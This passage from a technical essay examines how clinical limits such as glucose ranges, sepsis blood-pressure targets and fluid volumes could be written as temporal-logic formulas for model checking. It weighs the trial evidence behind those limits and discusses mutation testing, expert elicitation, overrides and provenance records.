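People share misconceptions, and language models share weaknesses, so two people or two models can make the same mistake. If two engineers were each wrong 28% of the time, like the researchers in the 2022 survey, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 8% of the time. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, about 25% of formulas were wrong overall. Given the actual error rate for each requirement, two randomly chosen formulas for the same requirement would both be wrong about 13% of the time, compared with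 about 6% if the errors had been spread evenly over the requirements. For the override requirement, the figure is 69%, and many of those formulas contained the same mistake.

Double encoding is therefore weakest when a sentence misleads nearly everyone. Repeated answers from one model are an even poorer safeguard. GPT 5.2 had the highest first-attempt accuracy but the least consistent formulas, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. People most often left out a G, while the models most often left out part of the requirement. Pairing a person with a model might therefore catch more errors than pairing two people or two models.

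### Deliberate mutation

An engineer can also put a known mistake into the formula and see whether the checks reveal it. Vacuity detection does this with one particular change, but the changes can also imitate mistakes that people and language models often make. For the lockout formula G ( dose → X ( ¬dose W expired ) ), with a ten-minute timer, three such changes are:

| Mutated formula | Mistake | Trace that exposes it | Original | Mutant |
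|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose → X ( ¬dose W expired ) | Missing G | Doses at minutes 5 and 6 | rejects | accepts |
| G ( dose → X ¬dose ) | Missing "until" | Doses at minutes 0 and 2 | rejects | accepts |
| G ( dose → X ( ¬dose U expired ) ) | U instead of W | Dose at minute 0, then a nurse switches the pump off for good and the timer never runs out | accepts | rejects |

If a physician rejects the traces with early doses and accepts the one in which the nurse switches the pump off, those answers rule out all three mutants. If any mutant matches the original on every trace shown to the expert, the engineer needs another trace.

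The engineer can also add a deliberate fault to the model, for instance by letting the pump give a second dose after four minutes. If the checker still reports that the lockout holds, the formula is too weak or its propositions refer to the wrong events.

Mutants can also test the reviewer. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, because people asked whether a single one is valid tend to say yes. An engineer could show the physician the original and its mutants in random order, with example traces for each. If the physician can't pick out the original, they haven't confirmed it. But mutation only covers mistakes that someone has thought of. For example, if *dose* leaves out injections given by hand, so does every formula in the table.

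## How reliable the expert limits are

A physician can pick the right formula out of a set of mutants and still be wrong about the medicine. Formal methods can't show that the number in a limit is good for patients. The best evidence comes from clinical trials that randomly assign patients to different limits and count the deaths. Two limits in intensive care have had several such trials: the blood glucose range and the blood pressure target in sepsis.

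### Tight glucose control

Seriously ill people often have high blood glucose, even without diabetes, and those with high levels die more often. A 2001 trial in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether lowering glucose would save lives among 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit. One group received enough insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL, while the target for the other was 180 to 200 mg/dL. In the group with the lower target, 7.2% died in hospital, compared with 10.9% in the other, according to *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*.

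Professional bodies soon adopted the tight range. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that an American programme for surgical care made strict glucose control a quality measure. Two American medical societies then recommended tight control for critically ill patients in general, in 2007 and 2008, citing grade A evidence. But *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) noted that such recommendations rested largely on one trial in one surgical unit.

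Other trials did not repeat the result. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* reports that the Leuven team ran a second trial on medical patients and found no effect on deaths. Another trial, VISEP, stopped early because tight control caused too many episodes of low glucose. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) then reported NICE-SUGAR, a much larger trial in 42 hospitals that compared a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a target of 180 mg/dL or less.

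| Trial | Patients | Deaths with tight control | Deaths with looser control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven 2001, surgical | 1,548 | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| Leuven 2006, medical | 1,200 | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| VISEP, severe sepsis | 488 | 39.7% | 35.4% |
| NICE-SUGAR 2009, mixed | 6,104 | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Pooled data from 20 trials, 2024 | 14,171 | 27.3% | 26.8% |

The first and last rows show deaths in hospital, and the others show deaths within 90 days. The death rates for Leuven 2006 and VISEP come from *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care*.

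In NICE-SUGAR, tight control led to about one additional death for every 38 patients, though the increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Glucose fell to 40 mg/dL or less in 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the other group. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults*, by Adigbli, Li and colleagues, found no clear difference in deaths, more than three times the risk of severe low glucose, and no subgroup that benefited. The safest conclusion is that tight control does not save lives on average and exposes patients to a serious hazard, but how many deaths it causes is less certain.

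Feeding may explain part of the difference between Leuven and the other trials. The Leuven patients received 200 to 260 grams of glucose a day through a vein, more than in any other trial. NICE-SUGAR patients received about 23 grams a day this way, because most patients' nutrition went into the stomach or gut. Flemish researchers later tested tight control in patients who received no early feeding through a vein and found that it did not change mortality. If feeding is the explanation, the 2001 rule had an unstated environment assumption that patients were receiving large amounts of glucose through a vein.

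### The tight target as a formula

Written as a formula, the NICE-SUGAR target is

G ( g ≥ 81 ∧ g ≤ 108 )

No controller could satisfy it, because the patients' glucose averaged about 145 mg/dL at the start. An engineer would have to limit the controller's own actions instead, for example

G ( g > 108 → X more_insulin )

G ( g < 81 → X less_insulin )

A controller can always obey these two rules, and a model checker could prove that it does. The comparison group's rule is just as easy to encode:

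G ( start_insulin → g > 180 )

If a patient's glucose is steady at 130, the tight rules require the controller to increase the insulin, but the comparison rule forbids it from starting any. A checker would pass a controller that correctly followed either rule.

In the trial, staff followed a computerised treatment algorithm on a secure website, so patients in the tight-control group were treated roughly as such a controller would have treated them. At the trial's death rates, tight control would have led to about 26 more deaths per 1,000 patients than the looser rule, even with every formula satisfied.

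A proved controller might have done better or worse than the staff. Average glucose in the tight-control group was 115, slightly above the target, and software that never skipped an adjustment might have brought it lower and detected falling glucose sooner. Closer control could have prevented some of the deaths if they came from episodes of very low glucose, but it could have caused more if they came from the insulin itself. Finfer and colleagues found that the additional deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory causes, but they did not collect data on the mechanism.

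### A blood pressure of 65

In septic shock, fluids alone cannot keep a patient's blood pressure up, so doctors add a vasopressor. The current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), recommends an initial mean arterial pressure target of 65 mmHg rather than a higher one. The main trial behind this target compared 65 to 70 mmHg with 80 to 85 mmHg. Within 90 days, 42.3% of the lower-target group and 43.8% of the higher-target group had died, according to the German *S3 guideline on sepsis*. The higher target caused more irregular heartbeats.

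Two later trials enrolled only people aged 65 or older. In one, with 2,463 patients, 41.0% of those given a target of 60 to 65 died within 90 days, compared with 43.8% of those given usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The other, OPTPRESS, compared targets of 65 to 70 and 80 to 85 in 518 patients at 29 Japanese hospitals. *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic Ischemia and Mortality* reports that more patients died with the higher target and that the researchers stopped the trial early because of the harm. In *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock*, Long and Gottlieb (2026) estimate that the overall death rate was 3.4 percentage points higher with higher targets after 28 days, but they found no difference after 90 days.

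These results are fairly good evidence against aiming well above 65. They are much weaker evidence for a hard floor at 65, which an engineer might write as

G ( pressure ≥ 65 )

A target is a value to aim for, and pressure moves above and below it. Prescott and colleagues also note that nobody can hold pressure at exactly 65 mmHg, so staff should accept a range such as 5 mmHg either side. Suppose a patient's pressure swings by 8 mmHg in each direction. To keep it from ever falling below 65, a controller would have to aim for an average of 73. That was the average under usual care in the 2,463-patient trial, where the group with the lower target averaged 67 and needed less vasopressor. An engineer who made the target a hard lower limit would therefore bring back the higher pressure, which the trials gave no reason to prefer.

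A rule closer to the recommendation would limit the controller's actions at both ends of the range:

G ( pressure < 60 → X raise_dose )

G ( pressure > 70 → X ¬raise_dose )

Even this range doesn't suit everyone. For patients aged 65 or older, Prescott and colleagues now suggest an initial range of 60 to 65. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) had already written in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that a single pressure target in sepsis was beginning to seem inappropriate.

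### How much advice rests on strong evidence

Glucose and blood pressure are unusual in having large trials. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the list of recommendations from the American society that co-funded the guideline, gives a certainty of evidence for each graded statement. The list includes these numerical limits:

| Limit | Wording | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
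| At most 30 cm H₂O of pressure in the lungs after a ventilator breath, in severe lung failure | recommend | high |
| Breaths of 6 mL/kg instead of over 10, in severe lung failure | recommend | high |
| Initial blood pressure of 65 mmHg | recommend | moderate |
| Initial blood pressure of 60 to 65 from age 65 | suggest | low |
| At least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first 3 hours | suggest | low |
| Intensive care within 6 hours, if needed | suggest | low |
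| Antibiotics within 1 hour in septic shock | recommend | very low |
| Surgery or drainage to remove the source of infection within 6 hours | suggest | very low |

The two ventilator limits are the best candidates for hard boundaries in this table, because ventilators control air pressure and breath size directly and trials support the numbers. The evidence for all three time limits is of low or very low certainty, although temporal logic can express them easily.

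A recommendation's wording only partly indicates how firmly a system should enforce a limit. "Suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, and Prescott and colleagues warn that these are less likely to suit rigid enforcement. "Recommend" marks a strong one, but a panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when delay could be fatal, as it did for antibiotics. Panels also grade the same number differently. The German guideline strongly recommends 65 mmHg, with 100% agreement, while *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* only suggests it, on weak evidence. If engineers made every strong recommendation a hard limit and every conditional one a soft limit, the same pump would need different rules in the two countries.

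Trial evidence is limited in cardiology as well as in sepsis. In 2019, Alexander Fanaroff and others reviewed almost 3,000 recommendations in American cardiology guidelines and found that several randomised trials supported 8.5% of them. The figure was about 11% in a similar count ten years earlier.

Accepted medical practices often fail when someone tests them. Vinay Prasad and others searched the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 for studies of established practices. Of the 363 they found, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. A 2019 search of about 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals found 396 reversals of established practice. Researchers tend to test the practices they already doubt, so the 40% can't be applied to medical rules in general. Still, an expert's confidence or a rule's long use is weak support for a limit that no trial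 has tested.

### Four faults in expert knowledge

A limit can be wrong for nearly everyone, out of date, right on average but wrong for a subgroup, or disputed among experts. The last column shows the most that a model checker or related solver could contribute.

| Fault | Case | What a checker could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Tight glucose control in general intensive care | Nothing, unless the model already includes the harm |
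| Out of date | No vasopressor until a central line is in place | A clash with the newer rule, once someone adds it |
| Wrong for a subgroup | A pressure target of 65 for older patients | Patients for whom the general rule and the subgroup's rule conflict |
| Disputed | 30 mL/kg of fluid as a minimum or as a maximum | How little behaviour satisfies both sides |

The tight glucose rule was wrong, but a checker could find the fault only with a model in which insulin at a glucose of 130 raises the risk of death. Nobody knew about this risk before the trials. An engineer working in 2005 would probably have used the Leuven results to build the opposite assumption into the model, and the checker would have confirmed that the tight rule saved lives.

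**Out of date.** Doctors traditionally gave vasopressors only through a central line, a tube into a large vein, because a leak from a small vein in the arm can kill the surrounding tissue. As a formula, the rule is

¬vasopressor W central_line

Prescott and colleagues suggest starting the vasopressor through a small vein instead of waiting for a central line. In seven studies with 1,657 patients, about 6% had complications from this, so there was a reason for the old rule to wait, but waiting leaves a patient in shock without treatment. Suppose a hospital keeps the old rule and adds another that a vasopressor must start within 15 minutes of shock. Since placing the line can take 30 minutes, a realizability check would show that no controller can meet both rules. It would not show which rule is obsolete, and it would find no conflict if the old rule were the only one.

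**Wrong for a subgroup.** Take a 70-year-old with a pressure of 62. A general rule to raise the vasopressor dose below 65 requires an increase. A rule based on the newer range for older patients forbids one:

G ( ( age ≥ 65 ∧ pressure ≥ 60 ) → X ¬raise_dose )

An SMT solver given both rules would return this patient as an example of a conflict. Findings from different subgroups can also support opposite targets. In the trial comparing targets of 65 to 70 and 80 to 85, patients with chronic high blood pressure were 10.5 percentage points less likely to need dialysis or similar kidney treatment with the higher target. Many older people have chronic high blood pressure, so the 70-year-old could belong to both groups. Choosing which exception applies requires medical evidence, and a finding in one subgroup of one trial may be due to chance.

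**Disputed.** Prescott and colleagues suggest *at least* 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-funded their guideline, suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg in the initial phase. If both refer to the same period, the formulas are

fluid ≥ 30

fluid ≤ 30

A consistency check passes because exactly 30 mL/kg satisfies both limits. This is a poor compromise, since neither group believes that every patient needs exactly that amount. If a solver returned 30 as the only solution, the engineer would at least learn of the dispute. Prescott and colleagues argue that most patients with low blood pressure from sepsis benefit from 30 mL/kg or more, and that harm generally begins at far larger volumes, such as over 50 mL/kg. But no prospective trial has compared different initial volumes, so the 30 mL/kg figure comes from observational studies.

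Solvers are better at finding faults within a limit than at judging its medical value. For example, the sepsis guideline's table for converting 30 mL/kg into litres gives 3.3 litres for someone 1.9 metres tall who weighs 110 kg, but 3.0 litres at 120 kg, because the calculation changes from actual to adjusted weight for patients with obesity. A solver could find this drop by searching for two patients of the same height where the heavier one gets less fluid, and a clinician could then decide whether it is acceptable. The printed definition of adjusted weight also mistakenly includes adjusted weight on both sides, so an engineer who encoded it literally would get the wrong volumes.

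### Sources and review dates

The simplest safeguard is to store each limit with its origin. An entry for the pressure limit might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Initial target of 65 mmHg, within 5 either side |
| Applies to | Adults under 65 with septic shock |
| Source | International sepsis guideline, 2026 |
| Certainty | Moderate |
| Status | Carried over from 2021 with a new remark |
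| Next review | At the next edition, or after a new large trial |

The status field matters because a recently published statement can rest on an old evidence review. Prescott and colleagues label each statement as new, revisited or carried over. The panel voted again on carried-over statements but did not repeat the search for evidence. The suggestion to admit patients to intensive care within six hours was carried over, so its 2026 date shows only that the panel still agreed with it.

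Such a record could have limited the spread of tight glucose control. An entry reading "one trial, one surgical unit, patients fed glucose through a vein" would have warned a hospital that wanted to apply the rule to medical patients. It would not have shown that the rule was harmful, because the trial that could establish this had not finished.

Habli and colleagues recommend a broader version of the record, called a safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writing one brings out unstated assumptions. They also argue that safety cases for AI systems have to change during use, because clinical practice changes and the system alters how staff work. For a temporal-logic boundary, this means repeating the check whenever someone revises a limit or an environment assumption. Finding a clinician to review the evidence usually takes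 longer than the check.

### Asking several experts

In structured elicitation, each expert independently gives a number and a reason, then sees the others' answers and may revise. The engineer keeps the full spread of answers as well as the final number. Guideline panels do something similar. The sepsis panel had 69 members and required at least 80% agreement among those voting, with up to three rounds of voting on a new statement.

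The spread of experts' answers can show that a single hard limit would be premature. Among the sepsis panel members who said they are willing to give vasopressors through a small vein, 12% stop as soon as a central line is possible, 47% continue for up to 6 hours, 14% continue for up to 24 hours, and 28% have no set limit. A hard limit of 6 hours would forbid what about 40% of these specialists do.

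Eliciting limits from several experts can reveal where they disagree, but not an error they all share. Several professional bodies made such an error when they agreed on tight glucose control. Experts who have read the same trial don't form their opinions independently, so asking ten of them adds little to asking two.

### Checking a range of thresholds

When experts give different numbers, an engineer can repeat the check for each, much as researchers varied the cut-offs when they compared the AI Clinician with doctors. For some rules, one proof is enough. A controller that satisfies

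G ( pressure < 70 → vasopressor )

also satisfies the same rule with 65 or 60, because every pressure below 60 is also below 70. The strictest version therefore covers the others logically. Medically it may be the worst of the three, since it also requires the drug for a patient at 68. Engineers usually think of a stricter rule as safer, and the trials of higher pressure targets are a good reason not to assume this in medicine.

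One way to test an expert limit is to vary it and see which decisions change. If a controller acts differently at 60 and 65 for only a few patients, the choice matters little and an expert can review those patients. If thousands of decisions change, the limit needs better evidence before anyone makes it a hard limit. This test works only if the values tried include a suitable limit. In 2005 an engineer might have varied the upper glucose limit from 100 to 120 mg/dL, and every value would have been too low. Jacobi, Honarmand and Bircher (2024), in *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults*, suggest a range of 140 to 200 for adults over a range of 80 to 139. They also call for trials of personal targets based on a patient's usual glucose level before the illness.

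### Overrides

Overrides protect patients whom a rule doesn't fit, and a log of them can show where the rule causes trouble. In NICE-SUGAR, treating physicians withdrew 115 patients from tight control and 48 from the looser rule. A hospital that saw twice as many overrides for one rule as for another would have reason to investigate the difference. But the physicians knew which group each patient was in, so some withdrawals may reflect doubts they already had.

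Overrides could not have prevented most of the harm. Physicians withdrew fewer than 4% of the tight-control patients, and they usually had no visible sign that the rule was causing harm. In a unit that treated 100 patients under each rule, about 27 or 28 would die under tight control and 25 under the looser rule, but chance alone often produces a difference of 6 deaths between groups of that size. Detecting the increase took 6,000 patients, more than any doctor treats.

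Habli and colleagues describe a further problem when software advises and the clinician decides. If clinicians work out their own answer each time, the software adds little, but if they accept its advice without doing so, their power to override it is only nominal. Requiring a short reason for each override would make the log more informative, but it could also discourage a tired doctor from overriding the software.

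### Can an explicit limit be corrected?

Defenders of explicit limits can accept all of this and still argue that an explicit limit is easier to test and correct. Researchers could run the NICE-SUGAR trial because tight glucose control was a definite rule, with two numbers that hospitals could follow or not. The recommended numbers also changed with the evidence. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* traces how recommendations moved from an upper limit of 110 mg/dL for surgical patients to about 150 for severe sepsis, and then to looser control. An engineer can make the same change to a formula by editing one number and running the checker again.

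A learned policy has no such number to edit. Habli and colleagues note that the AI Clinician works without a pressure target, and they consider this an advantage because it avoids an arbitrary cut-off. But the system learned from the records of doctors who generally did have a target, so their limit may still influence its advice in a way nobody can inspect. If specialists now accept 60 to 65 for older patients, its developers would have to retrain it on new records or add the limit as an explicit rule. When a threshold is learned inside an expert's rule, as in the insulin monitor, a clinician can at least read the number, but not the medical reason for it.

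The reply is convincing if someone inspects the limits. Being explicit also helped the wrong glucose rule spread, because a definite range is easy to turn into a quality measure and enforce. The American College of Physicians advised against tight glucose control in critically ill patients in 2011, two years after NICE-SUGAR and ten years after the Leuven trial.
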